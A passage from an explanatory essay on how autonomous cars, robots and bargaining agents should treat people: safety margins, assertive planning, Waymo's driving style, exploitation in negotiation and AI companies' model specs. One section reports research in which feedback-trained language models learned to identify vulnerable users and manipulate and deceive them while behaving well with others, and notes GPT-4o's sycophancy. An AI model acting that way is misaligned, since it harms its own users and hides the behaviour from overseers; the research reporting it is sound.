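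Responsibility-Sensitive Safety allows a limited form of the same reliance on others, letting a car count on other drivers to respond within stated limits. Its guarantee depends on those limits, but at least they are public and a regulator can check them against how people drive. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject a stricter rule, that a car may change lanes only if nobody else would have to adjust, as over-cautious because the car would block traffic. Other researchers would keep the robot from freezing by having it sometimes refuse to yield, as in the Sequential Chicken model.

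### Margins that allow for the reaction

Several recent methods try to account for people's reactions without giving up the guarantee. In Huang and colleagues' method, the robot makes a plan, simulates how the people around it would respond, and sets the margin from the prediction errors in that simulation. It then plans again with the new margin and can repeat the cycle several times before it moves.

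In tests with ten simulated people, 93% of predictions stayed within the margin for the full 1.25 seconds they covered. The figure was 85% with a fixed margin set from simulations without a robot, and 91% with a margin that widened when recent predictions failed. The robot took 11.1 seconds a trip, compared with 11.4 with the fixed margin. But it completed 98 of 100 trips without a collision, compared with 99 with the fixed margin, so the better coverage did not make it measurably safer.

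The guarantee for a whole crowd is also much weaker than these figures suggest. Huang and colleagues prove that the chance of avoiding everyone is at least

1 − α × (number of people) × (number of time steps).

They set α to 5%, so with ten people and five time steps the lower bound is 1 − 2.5, which is below zero and guarantees nothing. For a 90% guarantee, α would have to be 0.2%, which requires at least 499 recorded errors for each time step and probably a much larger margin, and that brings back the freezing problem. When Huang and colleagues' robot can't find a path that respects its margins, it follows its last workable plan, and the guarantee lapses if it does so for more than the 1.25 seconds.

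The tests also simulated people with the same program the robot used to set its margin, and real people would not match that program so well. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise a deeper problem, which is that a simulator may be accurate for one way of driving and wrong for a new one, because the new way may confuse people in ways nobody thought to include.

Binny and Dixit instead put the vehicle back among the others after each change of margin, record what happens, retrain the predictor, and set the margin again. With three vehicles, also simulated, this cut the share of positions outside the predicted zone from 40% to 7%, within the 10% target, and 97% of runs succeeded. Without retraining, the share was 11%, and the margins began to drift again if the process continued.

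Repeated adjustment leaves the agent exposed in the meantime, since each new margin comes from people's reactions to the previous plan. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore add an allowance for the next reaction:

new margin ≥ measured error + β × (change in the agent's plan)

where β is the most that people's paths can shift for each unit of change in the plan. The agent starts with a very large margin and reduces it in steps, small enough that people's reactions can't outrun the allowance. In a simulation with drones, for example, the starting margin was 8 metres, and the first measurements supported one of about 1.3. The method reduced it only to 3.8 metres at first, and reached about 1 metre after five rounds.

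They also simulated a car and a pedestrian who veered away from it, contrary to the car's predictions. The target was for the pedestrian to stay inside the predicted zone 90% of the time. When they set the margin only once, the pedestrian was almost never inside the zone. When they reset the margin each round without the allowance, the results were just as bad in the early rounds but then recovered. With the allowance, the method met the target throughout while the margin shrank. A pedestrian who leaves the zone won't necessarily be hit, especially when moving away from the car, but the guarantee has still failed.

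The proof assumes that a small change in the agent's plan causes at most a small change in what people do. This is plausible for walkers who drift a little to one side, but less so at the bridge, where the driver either goes or waits. If the agent approaches slightly more slowly, a driver who was going to wait may decide to go, and a modest allowance does not cover so large a change. The method also needs a starting margin that is known to be safe. In the car simulation, it repeated each plan 1,000 times before changing it.

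None of these methods for adjusting the margin has evidence from real people. Varga, Brand and colleagues tested a related idea, without such a guarantee, in *Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Decision-Making for Socially-Compliant Autonomous Driving* (2025). In their study, 25 people crossed a virtual street in front of an automated vehicle and could act as they liked. One planner predicted that pedestrians would be more willing to cross the more time they had to spare. A second used simpler rules to account for their intentions, and a third was cautious and ignored how they might react.

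The two planners that accounted for the pedestrian generally finished sooner than the cautious one, and participants tended to rate them higher. These planners also left less time and distance between the vehicle and the person, so at least some of the time they saved came from reducing the safety margin. The participants seemed content with that tradeoff, but they experienced it in a simulator, where the car could not hit them.

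## Fourth view: the agent should act assertively

Trautman's cafeteria robot did best when it expected people to make room. Supporters of the fourth view also argue that if people respond to what an agent does, the agent should choose its movements partly to influence those responses, and should move early and visibly to go first.

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) argue in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* that most autonomous cars were "defensive and opaque" because they predicted where other drivers would go and then stayed out of their way. A defensive car wastes time waiting for gaps that nobody has a reason to offer. An opaque car is hard for other drivers to read. If it stops short of the one-lane bridge to see what the oncoming driver will do, that driver can't tell whether the car is giving way, and if both hold back, each loses 2. People handle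 this better in heavy traffic. Sadigh points out in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* that a driver who wants to change lanes starts nudging into the next lane, and the cars there slow down.

### Planning through the person's response

Sadigh and colleagues turned this habit into a planning method. The car repeats four steps many times during an encounter:

1. It considers a plan for its own next few movements.
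2. It predicts the driver's best response to that plan.
3. It scores the two sets of movements together, using its own reward.
4. It picks the plan with the highest score, carries out the first movement, and starts again.

In symbols, if the car's plan is r and the driver's movements are h, the predicted response is

h*(r) = the h that maximizes the driver's reward, given r,

and the car chooses

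the r that maximizes the car's reward, given r and h*(r).

At the bridge, if the agent visibly goes, the driver will lose 100 by going or 1 by waiting, so the driver waits and the agent loses nothing. If the agent visibly waits, the driver goes and the agent loses 1. The agent therefore goes. Both sides face the same table of losses, but whoever commits first gets the better outcome.

To predict how drivers will respond, the car needs to know what they want. Sadigh and colleagues recorded one person driving in a simulator and looked for the reward function that best explained the recordings. The function was a weighted sum of simple features, such as speed, distance from the middle of the lane and distance from other cars.

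They then tested the planner on ten licensed drivers, who used a steering wheel and pedals in a simple simulator. In each test, the car earned extra reward for affecting the driver in a particular way.

| Effect that earned the extra reward | What the car did | What the drivers did |
|---|---|---|
| The driver slows down | Merged in front of the driver | Drove more slowly |
| The driver moves to one side | Blocked two lanes | Moved towards the third lane |
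| The driver goes first at an intersection | Reversed slightly | Went first more often |

All three effects were statistically significant. The manoeuvres came out of the optimization, and nobody had programmed them. The last row also shows that influencing a person can be polite, since the car did so to give way more clearly.

These tests show that a car can influence what drivers do, but not that the drivers were better off, and in the first two the car got in their way on purpose. The real drivers also didn't respond exactly as the model predicted, and the method has little room for error at the bridge. Suppose a share q of drivers will go whatever the agent does, and the rest respond as predicted. The agent's average loss is 100q if it goes and 1 if it waits, so going is better only if q is below 1%.

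Learned driver models are much less reliable than that. *A Human Factors Approach to Validating Driver Models for Interaction-aware Automated Vehicles* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2022) tested a model learned in a similar way and found that only 40% of its predictions had the correct tactical behaviour, roughly the choice of manoeuvre.

The method also assumes that the driver takes the car's plan as given and doesn't try to influence it. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) relaxes this assumption. The car solves a simplified game in which it and the driver can influence each other over a longer period, and uses the result to guide its moment-to-moment planning. It also allows for drivers who don't always choose their best option.

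### Nudging to find out who is paying attention

A car can also use its movements to learn what kind of driver it faces. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, add a term to the car's reward:

reward = ordinary reward + λ × (uncertainty about the driver before the move − uncertainty after it)

where λ sets how much the car values information. With this term, a car might edge into the next lane because attentive drivers will react and distracted ones won't.

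Eight people drove in the simulator, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The car that nudged was significantly better at telling attentive drivers from distracted ones than a car that only observed. When a driver seemed distracted, the nudging car went back to its own lane, or stopped inching into the intersection and sometimes reversed to make room.

This partly answers the worry about unreliable predictions, because the agent can check the driver before it commits. But one check may not be enough. Suppose half of all drivers at the bridge are distracted and will go whatever happens. When the agent inches forward, 90% of attentive drivers slow down, and so do 10% of distracted ones, for some unrelated reason. If the driver slows down, the chance that they are distracted falls from 50% to 10%, but the agent needs it to be no more than 1% before going. A second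 independent sign brings it to 1.2%, and a third to 0.14%. The agent therefore needs three clear signs, which it may not get in a short encounter.

### Counting the cost to the person

In the bridge example, the driver always waits because the agent's reward doesn't include the driver's losses. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, noticed that better planning had exposed this problem. Selfish goals did little harm when cars merely stayed out of people's way, but the same goals led cars to cut people off once they could anticipate how people would respond.

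Sun and colleagues therefore add a courtesy term to what the car tries to minimize:

total cost = the car's own cost + λ × courtesy cost

courtesy cost = max(0, the person's cost under the car's plan − the person's cost in a comparison case)

The car receives a penalty for making the person worse off than in the comparison case but no reward for making them better off. Sun and colleagues base this on the psychological finding that people feel losses more strongly than gains. They also didn't want to penalize the car for losses it had not caused, which could make it too cautious.

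Much depends on which of three comparison cases is used. In one, the agent is already heading for the bridge fast enough to get there first.

| Comparison case | Driver's loss in that case | Courtesy cost if the agent goes first |
|---|---|---|
| The agent isn't on the road | 0 | 1 |
| The agent does whatever is best for the driver | 0 | 1 |
| The agent carries on as before | 1 | 0 |

Under either of the first two comparisons, an agent with λ above 1 waits, because the penalty is λ for going and 1 for waiting. Under the last comparison, it goes first however large λ is. Sun and colleagues found the same difference in a simulation where a person wanted to turn right in front of the car. The car slowed down for them under the first two comparisons and went first under the last. A developer who wants real courtesy should be wary of the last comparison, because a car that has already started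 to cut in can treat finishing the manoeuvre as having no penalty.

In other simulations, a selfish car merged so closely that the driver behind had to brake. As λ increased, the car left a larger gap, until the driver no longer had to slow down. When there was a third car and λ was high enough, the courteous car even backed up to block that car so that the human driver could pass. Sun and colleagues accept that this may not be practical on real roads. It also shows that a car that is courteous to only one driver can obstruct others.

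They also looked for courtesy in human driving, using 153 lane changes recorded on Interstate 80 in California. They fitted one cost function with the courtesy term and one without it to 100 of the lane changes, then tried to reproduce the other 53 with each. The function with the courtesy term came significantly closer to what the drivers had done, which suggests people take the driver behind into account when they merge. However, the fitted weight on smooth acceleration also rose more than a hundredfold when they added the courtesy term, so courtesy may not explain all of the improvement.

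Sun and colleagues say that λ is hard to set, and that copying it from human drivers may not give the car the values people want. The courtesy term also relies on the same predictions as the rest of the plan. If the car wrongly predicts that a driver will brake gently, it will underestimate both the inconvenience to that driver and the danger.

### Sequential Chicken

The planners described so far assume that people respond sensibly to a car that goes first, which leaves unexplained why anyone should believe the car will go first. A pedestrian who knows that a car always stops can ignore its approach, however boldly it moves.

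Sequential Chicken, the model that Soni and Fox tested on real pedestrians, deals with this problem. It is named after the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In the model, a vehicle and a pedestrian approach a point where their paths cross. Each path is divided into boxes, and on every turn both sides choose at the same moment to move one box (SLOW) or two (FAST). If both are in the last two boxes at once, they crash. The model measures all gains and losses in seconds, so a crash counts as the amount of time a person would give up to avoid it.

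Let v(y, x, t) be the pair of values the two sides can expect when the vehicle is y boxes away and the pedestrian x boxes away on turn t. This is the equilibrium value of a small game whose outcomes are the positions on the next turn:

| | Pedestrian SLOW | Pedestrian FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle SLOW | v(y−1, x−1, t+1) | v(y−1, x−2, t+1) |
| Vehicle FAST | v(y−2, x−1, t+1) | v(y−2, x−2, t+1) |

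A computer solves this backwards from the end, where either someone has passed or both have crashed. When the two sides are equally placed, each chooses SLOW or FAST at random, with probabilities that depend on the distance. If one goes SLOW while the other goes FAST, the tie is broken. Both then go FAST, and the one that didn't yield passes first.

The last chance to avoid a crash comes when each side is three boxes away. If both go FAST they crash at once, and if both go SLOW they crash on the next turn, so they are safe only if they choose differently. Each therefore yields with probability of about one half. Farther away, if both go SLOW, they lose only a little time and can try again, so most encounters should be settled well before the last chance.

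The vehicle always keeps some chance of not yielding, though it may be tiny, because otherwise other drivers would have no reason to wait. In the bridge example, the driver faces the same 2% threshold as the agent, and so goes whenever the agent's chance of going is below 2%. The agent only has to go slightly more than 2% of the time to give the driver a reason to wait.

The threat leads to some crashes. If the agent and the driver each go 2% of the time, they crash in about one meeting in 2,550, so a fleet with a thousand such meetings a day would have a crash every two or three days. Soni and Fox reply that the threat need not involve a collision. People dislike it when a vehicle comes uncomfortably close, and a small discomfort that happens often can deter them as much as a rare disaster.

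The model also applies to two sides of unequal strength, and there it conflicts directly with the second view. A car that would be harmed less by a crash than the pedestrian yields less often in equilibrium, while the pedestrian's behaviour stays the same, so the car goes first more often. Supporters of deference think the person's greater vulnerability is a reason for the car to yield more.

### The 2026 experiment

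Soni and Fox programmed their vehicle with this strategy. The 27 volunteers had to put one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to the vehicle's speed. Every half second, the vehicle checked whether it and the volunteer were heading for a collision. If they were, it played the game and halved its speed whenever the strategy's output was SLOW.

Of 5,773 recorded moments, 572 were contested, with neither side clearly going to pass first. The pedestrian went first in 57% of these and the vehicle in 43%. The chance that a pedestrian had yielded rose from almost zero at four metres from the crossing point to near certainty close to it. The model fitted this rise well with a crash penalty of 3 seconds.

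After each crossing, the experimenter moved the vehicle closer if the pedestrian had won and farther away if the pedestrian had lost, to produce as many close contests as possible. The 57% therefore doesn't measure how often pedestrians would win on a street. The experiment also had no vehicle that always yielded, so it can't show how much time the threat saved.

The low crash penalty is even harder to interpret. The vehicle was too slow to do much harm, and volunteers had been told that the safety passenger would step in if they were at risk. The passenger made three emergency stops, and the volunteers involved all said afterwards that they had been testing the passenger on purpose and would not otherwise have behaved so aggressively. The 3 seconds may therefore measure annoyance at a failed crossing, or discomfort at being close to the vehicle, more than fear of being hit.

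If the figure did apply to a real setting, such as slow delivery robots on a pavement, small threats would not work. In the bridge example, a crash loss of 3 raises the threshold to 50%, so a 2% chance of a collision would not make the driver wait.

The model also failed at close range. Within a metre of the crossing point, it predicts that pedestrians yield about half the time, but in the experiment nearly all of them did. Soni and Fox think surprise and discomfort may have made them freeze. This result is reassuring for safety, but the participants were attentive adults who knew they were playing a game with a vehicle.

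### Waymo's change of style

Waymo has tried a milder form of assertiveness on public roads. Its early cars were extremely deferential. Katherine Bindley, who covered the change for the Wall Street Journal, recalls in WRVO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that when a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo would always let the other go first. By 2025, a Waymo that arrived first was more likely to take its turn.

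The company confirms that it made the cars "confidently assertive" on purpose. A senior product director told Bindley that cars which are too passive can disrupt traffic. SFist (2025) reports that David Margines, another product director, told the San Francisco Chronicle that "Being an assertive driver means that you’re more predictable". Other drivers expect a car to go when it is its turn, and are surprised when it doesn't. This is also an argument about conventions, because a car that always gives way is following its own polite rule instead of the one other drivers expect.

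Critics point to behaviour that goes beyond a car taking its turn. Some cars changed lanes without signalling, and police in San Bruno stopped one for an illegal U-turn. Others began to roll forward at a crosswalk before the pedestrian had quite finished crossing. Many human drivers do this, but it can be illegal. Waymo told Bindley that it designs its cars to follow the rules of the road. Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, objects that driving more like a human undermines the main argument for replacing human drivers, which is safety.

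*A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2021) distinguishes road users who firmly claim a right of way they have from those who take one that belongs to somebody else. It is hard to see why anyone should object to the first kind of behaviour, as when a Waymo goes first because it arrived first. A Waymo that rolls towards a pedestrian on a crosswalk is taking the pedestrian's right of way. "Assertive" describes both behaviours, so a developer who makes a car more assertive in general may get more of each.

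The public evidence doesn't show whether the change made the cars safer or more dangerous. Margines said that the company's data showed an improvement, but SFist had not seen the data. Waymo's figure at the end of 2025, 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, doesn't compare the assertive cars with the deferential ones. Complaints about individual cars don't prove that the change did harm, either. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes how a Washington Post journalist recorded more than a dozen Waymos failing to stop at a marked crosswalk, months before reports of the new style. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports on a CNN investigation that found further close calls with pedestrians and cyclists after the change.

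### People who do not respond as predicted

Every method in this view relies on the person noticing the agent and adjusting to it. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki point out that these methods fail when someone is distracted or has a blocked view, because the two sides are then no longer playing the same game in the game-theoretic sense. The methods also fail with a blind pedestrian, who can't see a car edge forward. A young child may see the car but not understand what its movement means, or may run after a ball anyway.

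Assertive driving around such people has the usual risks without the benefits. They can't tell from a car inching forward that it is going first, and a small threat can't deter someone who doesn't know about it. A planner that expects everyone to respond will also predict that they will stop, because that is their best response, so it will be most confident in the cases where it is wrong.

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo hit a young pedestrian in Santa Monica. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the company reported the collision to NHTSA the same day and expected a federal investigation. The collision shows that these cars encounter children, though it is not evidence that their assertive style was to blame.

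At the bridge, even a few unresponsive drivers are enough to change the decision. If one driver in 50 hasn't noticed the agent, the agent loses 2 on average by going and 1 by waiting. An agent that counts the driver's losses equally with its own has even less reason to go. One of them has to lose 1 whoever goes first, so any risk of a crash makes waiting better. It needs another reason to assert itself, such as a queue behind it. With three cars queuing, going first becomes better if fewer than about 1.5% of drivers are unresponsive.

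Supporters can reply that the agent should assert itself only while it can still back down. A car that takes half a second to respond and brakes at 4 m/s² stops in about 0.6 metres from 1 m/s, but needs 17.5 metres from 10 m/s. So it can safely creep towards a gap to see whether the other driver reacts, but it shouldn't speed towards one. This limit is sensible, and the nudging cars in the simulator followed something like it when they retreated from distracted drivers.

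But the reply weakens the threat, because if a car always stops for people who seem not to have noticed it, anyone who learns this can make it stop by not looking. The car often can't tell whether a pedestrian who walks on at a steady pace is unaware of it or expects it to stop. Sequential Chicken works only if the car sometimes keeps going in that situation, and the person it then hits is likely to be one who never saw it.

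## Fifth view: the agent may take the advantage

People can take advantage of a car that stops for anyone who isn't looking. Some people also always stop for the car, which lets it take advantage of them. On the fifth view, an agent that knows this may do so. An assertive driver is trying to settle who goes first, but this agent already knows that it can go first as often as it likes.

### What counts as exploitation

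Exploitation means gaining from a person's weakness or predictability in a way that leaves the person worse off than a stated fair baseline. Two quantities measure it:

agent's gain = agent's loss under the baseline − agent's loss now

person's harm = person's loss now − person's loss under the baseline

Suppose a commuter meets the agent at the one-lane bridge every working day and always stops. If the agent also stops and flashes its lights, the commuter goes, so the agent chooses each day which of them loses 1. If the agent always goes first, the commuter loses 200 over 200 days, which is 100 more than if they took turns, and the agent loses 100 less.

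Other baselines give other answers:

| Baseline | Commuter's average loss under it | Extra loss if the agent always goes first |
|---|---|---|
| They take turns | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The agent isn't on the road | 0 | 1 |
| Both stop and nobody signals | 2 | −1 |

Measured against the last baseline, the agent does the commuter a favour by ending a standoff. A developer can define away any exploitation by picking a bad enough baseline, so the definition requires a stated one. Turn-taking is a reasonable choice here because neither side has a better claim to the bridge. If a road sign gave the agent's direction priority, the commuter would have to wait every day anyway, and the agent wouldn't be exploiting anyone by going first.

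### How reward maximization leads there

An agent can learn to take the advantage without being programmed to. If it minimizes only its own losses, it learns to go every time it meets someone who always stops, as with the timid practice partners under the first view.

Adding the commuter's losses to the agent's reward doesn't produce turn-taking either. Let g be the share of meetings in which the agent goes first, so that its average loss is 1 − g and the commuter's is g. If the commuter's losses count with weight w, the agent minimizes

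(1 − g) + w × g = 1 − (1 − w) × g.

The agent always goes first when w is below 1, never goes first when w is above 1, and has no preference when w is exactly 1. A developer who wants the agent to take turns has to penalize lopsided results, for instance by having the agent minimize (1 − g)² + g², which is lowest when g is ½.

An agent that predicts people badly can still have this advantage, because it only needs to know reliably that the commuter almost always yields. Going first is better than yielding if the chance that the commuter goes is below 1%, and about 300 meetings in which the commuter yields every time are enough to support that with 95% confidence. One car would need more than a year to collect that many meetings, but a fleet that pools its records of similar drivers might need a day.

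### The case for allowing it

The best examples for this view come from bargaining. Suppose an agent is buying a used bicycle for a user who would pay up to $100, from a seller who would accept $60. Splitting the gains equally would mean a price of $80. The seller's messages sound hurried, and the agent infers that the seller will accept $62.

Supporters say the agent should offer $62 because it owes loyalty to the user, and offering $80 would give away $18 of the user's money. Few people would rehire a human broker who did that without asking. The seller is also $2 better off than without a sale.

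People can legally bargain like this with each other. The law generally forbids fraud and threats, but it doesn't usually require a buyer to reveal their highest price or pay more than the seller will accept. It isn't obvious why the same bargain should be wrong when a program makes it for the buyer.

Restraint costs the principal even more when other agents don't show it. A considerate agent that pays a weak seller $80 may still pay $98 to a seller whose own agent bargains hard. Its users would notice and might switch to an agent that shows less restraint, so one developer's restraint may protect few sellers.

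### The case against allowing it

Hard bargaining between people is tolerable partly because the two sides are roughly alike. Each has some idea of the tricks the other might try, and can try them too. The bicycle seller can't tell that an agent has worked out how urgently they need to sell from the timing and wording of a few messages. The seller also can't use the same tactic on the agent, because a program doesn't get tired or need the cash by Friday.

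The commuter is in a worse position than the seller because the seller chose to put a bicycle up for sale, while the commuter only wanted to get to work. A commuter who refused to stop would lose 100 to teach a lesson to a program that may not be learning from the encounter.

Scale also matters, because a shrewd human buyer costs a few sellers a few dollars each, while a single policy running in thousands of copies can find every seller with the same weakness.

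The appeal to loyalty is weakened by its assumption that the principal wants every last dollar. Many people would be embarrassed to take advantage of a neighbour who needed money. An agent that hasn't asked its principal is guessing what the principal wants, as well as guessing about the seller.

Supporters can reply that sellers are free to use their own agents. That would restore some balance if the agents were about equally good.

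### When agents bargain for people

In *Project Deal*, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had Claude agents trade on behalf of employees in its San Francisco office for a week, with an agent on each side of every deal. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* describes four runs of the market. Two used only the larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and two mixed it with the smaller Haiku 4.5 to test what happens when agents are unevenly matched. In the mixed runs, people with an Opus agent completed about two more deals on average. Opus agents also sold the same item for $2.68 more and paid less when buying. Anthropic kept some details from participants until they had filled in a survey about how their agents had done.

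The sums were small, and the participants were colleagues trading items such as snowboards and ping-pong balls, rather than strangers who needed the money for rent. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that giving everybody an agent makes bargaining fair. People in an ordinary market also wouldn't know which model the other side was using.

A stronger agent doesn't always take more, though. In the simulated supply chains of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), GPT-5.2 as the buyer left more of the gains to the seller than weaker models did. A company that chose the more capable model for purchasing would not necessarily have got better prices. The experiment couldn't identify the cause, but habits from training are a plausible one. If so, developers largely control how hard their agents bargain.

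Agents that bargain aggressively can also reduce the total value the two sides get from a deal. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition between AI negotiators in which dominant agents earned more points from the deals they reached, but created less value together with the other side. A principal who looks only at their own score would pick the dominant agent, even though the two sides together could have gained more.

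Studies therefore need to measure the total and the shares separately. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compares only totals, in a game where players trade coloured chips for nine turns and each privately values the colours differently. People and GPT-4o achieved between 54% and 69% of the best possible total, and Gemini 1.5 Pro between 42% and 45%. Bayesian agents, which reason with explicit probabilities, reached 74% to 80%. These figures indicate how well each group finds good trades, but a group could reach 80% with one player taking nearly all of the gains.

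*Choose Your Agent* (2026) adds the missing measure by scoring each player's gain as well as the group's. It uses a similar game in which people can get help from an AI advisor, coach or delegate. If an agent raises its user's gain while the group's total stays the same, the other players' combined gain must have fallen. They have some protection that the commuter at the bridge lacks, because nobody in this game gains from a trade unless another player accepts it.

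### Models that single out susceptible users

In all these cases the agent takes advantage of someone on the other side. An agent can also take advantage of its own user if its reward depends on the user's approval.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users, similar to the thumbs-up ratings real users give. The models reliably learned to get good ratings through manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

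An agent can win more approval by manipulating only susceptible users. Suppose that 70% of users approve of an honest answer, while a manipulative answer wins the approval of 95% of susceptible users but only 30% of the others.

| Policy | Average approval, if 2% of users are susceptible |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 70.0% |
| Manipulative with everyone | 31.3% |
| Manipulative only with susceptible users | 70.5% |

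The targeted policy scores half a percentage point higher, and a training algorithm that optimizes for reward can find that difference. A developer may well miss it, because the average hardly changes and someone who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

Williams and Carroll also tried continuing the models' safety training and using another language model to filter out bad answers during training. These remedies helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others.

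The users in this experiment were simulated, but a related problem affected real users in April 2025. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts that an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o more sycophantic, against the company's published rules, and that OpenAI attributed this to how it had weighted different feedback signals. The episode supports the finding that training on feedback can teach a model to please people even when that doesn't serve them, though it isn't evidence that GPT-4o picked out vulnerable users.

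Loyalty can't justify what these models did, because the people they manipulated were their own principals. The experiment also shows that a badly chosen reward alone can lead an agent to exploit people, even when it has no rival party to serve.

### Models that prefer model-written text

An agent can put people at a disadvantage even when it isn't trying to gain anything from them. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) tested language models by having them choose between texts written by people and texts written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, including product descriptions and texts about scientific papers. The models mostly favoured the model-written texts. Laurito and colleagues warn that agents with this tendency could discriminate against people in general. For example, someone who wrote their own sales pitch might lose a contract to someone who had a chatbot write theirs.

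The models may have preferred the model-written texts simply because those texts were better. Laurito and colleagues therefore also had people choose between the texts, to see whether the models' preference was stronger than people's. That comparison depends on the quality of the judges and the texts, and both came up in an exchange of letters with critics after the study was published.

A reanalysis, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), found that models shared a preference for model-written text, but it detected no extra preference for text from the chooser's own model. The preference may therefore not come from models recognizing their own work. If that is right, the bias puts people who write for themselves at a small disadvantage, which a seller can escape by having almost any model rewrite the pitch.

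This is exploitation in the strict sense only if the agent or its principal gains from the bias, and a principal loses when its agent turns down the better offer. But the person who wrote the rejected offer is worse off than under equal treatment and has no way of knowing why.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies publish rules for how their models should treat people they don't work for. In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude's principals are Anthropic, the operators who build products with it, and the users who talk to it. Askell and Carlsmith, who wrote most of the document, distinguish between people whose instructions Claude should give weight to and people whose interests it should give weight to. People in a conversation who aren't principals belong only to the second group. If Claude translates for a user, the other speaker can't give it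 orders, but Claude should still care about that person's wellbeing.

In bargaining, Anthropic wants Claude to be "honest and considerate toward the other party", but without representing that party's interests. Claude should also "basically never" lie to or actively deceive anyone it is interacting with, though it may keep its opinions to itself. One reason Askell and Carlsmith give is that Claude talks to so many people that a lie that seems harmless in one conversation could damage trust in all the others.

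Under these rules, Claude could keep quiet about the bicycle buyer's $100 limit but could not invent a rival seller. It is less clear whether Claude could offer the hurried seller $62. The offer is honest, and Claude doesn't represent the seller, so the answer depends on what "considerate" requires.

OpenAI relies more on ranked instructions. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* ranks the company's fixed rules first, then its adjustable ones, then instructions from developers, then those from users. Text from anyone else, such as an email from the other side in a negotiation, has no authority unless someone higher in the ranking grants it. The people behind that text still have some protection, because the fixed rules include bans on breaking the law and on causing direct physical harm, and OpenAI commits itself not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation.

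OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version is based on five values, including care, which is relevant to bystanders. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says care includes attention to the circumstances of "those affected" and respect for social and professional norms.

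Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the commitment on manipulation hasn't changed, but the rule about controlling side effects has moved from the fixed rules to a level that users can explicitly override. A bystander's loss is often a side effect of someone else's task, so this could weaken the protection of people like the commuter. Mowshowitz regrets the move but also relays the opinion that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. A broader complaint is that many of the Model Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases. The hurried seller is one of these hard cases.

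The companies also differ on how far a model should act on its own idea of what is fair. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating values and judgment to imposing strict rules. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue independently. An OpenAI model that thought $62 was too low would therefore have less room to act on that view than Claude would, unless its user agreed.

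### Three tests for where influence becomes exploitation

All bargaining and most driving involve influencing people, so a ban on influence would be useless. Developers need a way to tell acceptable influence from exploitation, and three tests are available.

- The payoff test asks whether the person ends up worse off than under a fair baseline.
- The disclosure test asks whether the agent's strategy would still work if the person knew about it.
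- The refusal test asks whether the person could have said no without a serious loss.

They often disagree:

| What the agent does | Worse off than the baseline? | Works if disclosed? | Could the person refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes first at the bridge every day | Yes, compared with taking turns | Depends on what the commuter learns | No |
| Offers the hurried seller $62 | Yes, compared with an equal split; no, compared with no sale | Depends on what the seller learns | Only if the seller can wait |
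| Invents a rival seller | Yes, if the lie lowers the price below an equal split | No | Only on false information |
| Manipulates a susceptible user | Yes, compared with an honest answer | No | Perhaps not, given the weakness it targets |

The payoff test comes closest to measuring the harm itself, but its result depends on the baseline, which people will argue about. In bargaining, an equal split is hard even to calculate, because the agent doesn't know the seller's true minimum. An agent that predicts people badly will often get the split wrong.

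The disclosure test needs no baseline and catches lies immediately, but it is less reliable at the bridge. If the commuter learns only that the agent always goes first, stopping is still the better choice, since they lose 1 by stopping and 100 by going. The strategy still works after disclosure and may work better. But if the commuter learns that the agent goes first only with drivers who always stop, they have a reason to start rolling forward early, while both cars can still brake. So the agent has to disclose why it expects to win as well as what it will do.

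If the test applied to every private fact, it would also forbid ordinary haggling, since a seller who knew the buyer's limit would hold out for more. It works better when it covers only the agent's methods. An agent can disclose "I have a limit that I won't tell you" and still pass, but it would probably fail if it had to disclose "I offered you less because you sounded desperate."

The refusal test suits an agent that can't model people, because a developer can give people a way to refuse without knowing anything about them. For example, a shopping agent can leave its offer open overnight so that a hurried seller has time to ask around. But a formal right to refuse does little for someone who needs the money today, and a manipulated user may not want to refuse. On a road, people often have no way to refuse, so the developer has to choose a fair baseline in advance, such as taking turns,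 and build it into what the agent maximizes.

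## How much human data an agent needs

One factual dispute among the five views is whether self-play alone can produce an agent fit to operate around people. If it can, a developer needs only a simulator and a well-chosen reward. Otherwise, the developer also needs recordings of people and has to know how much to record. Driving offers the best evidence, because researchers have trained driving agents with and without human data and tested them in scenes taken from real traffic.

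### The case for self-play alone

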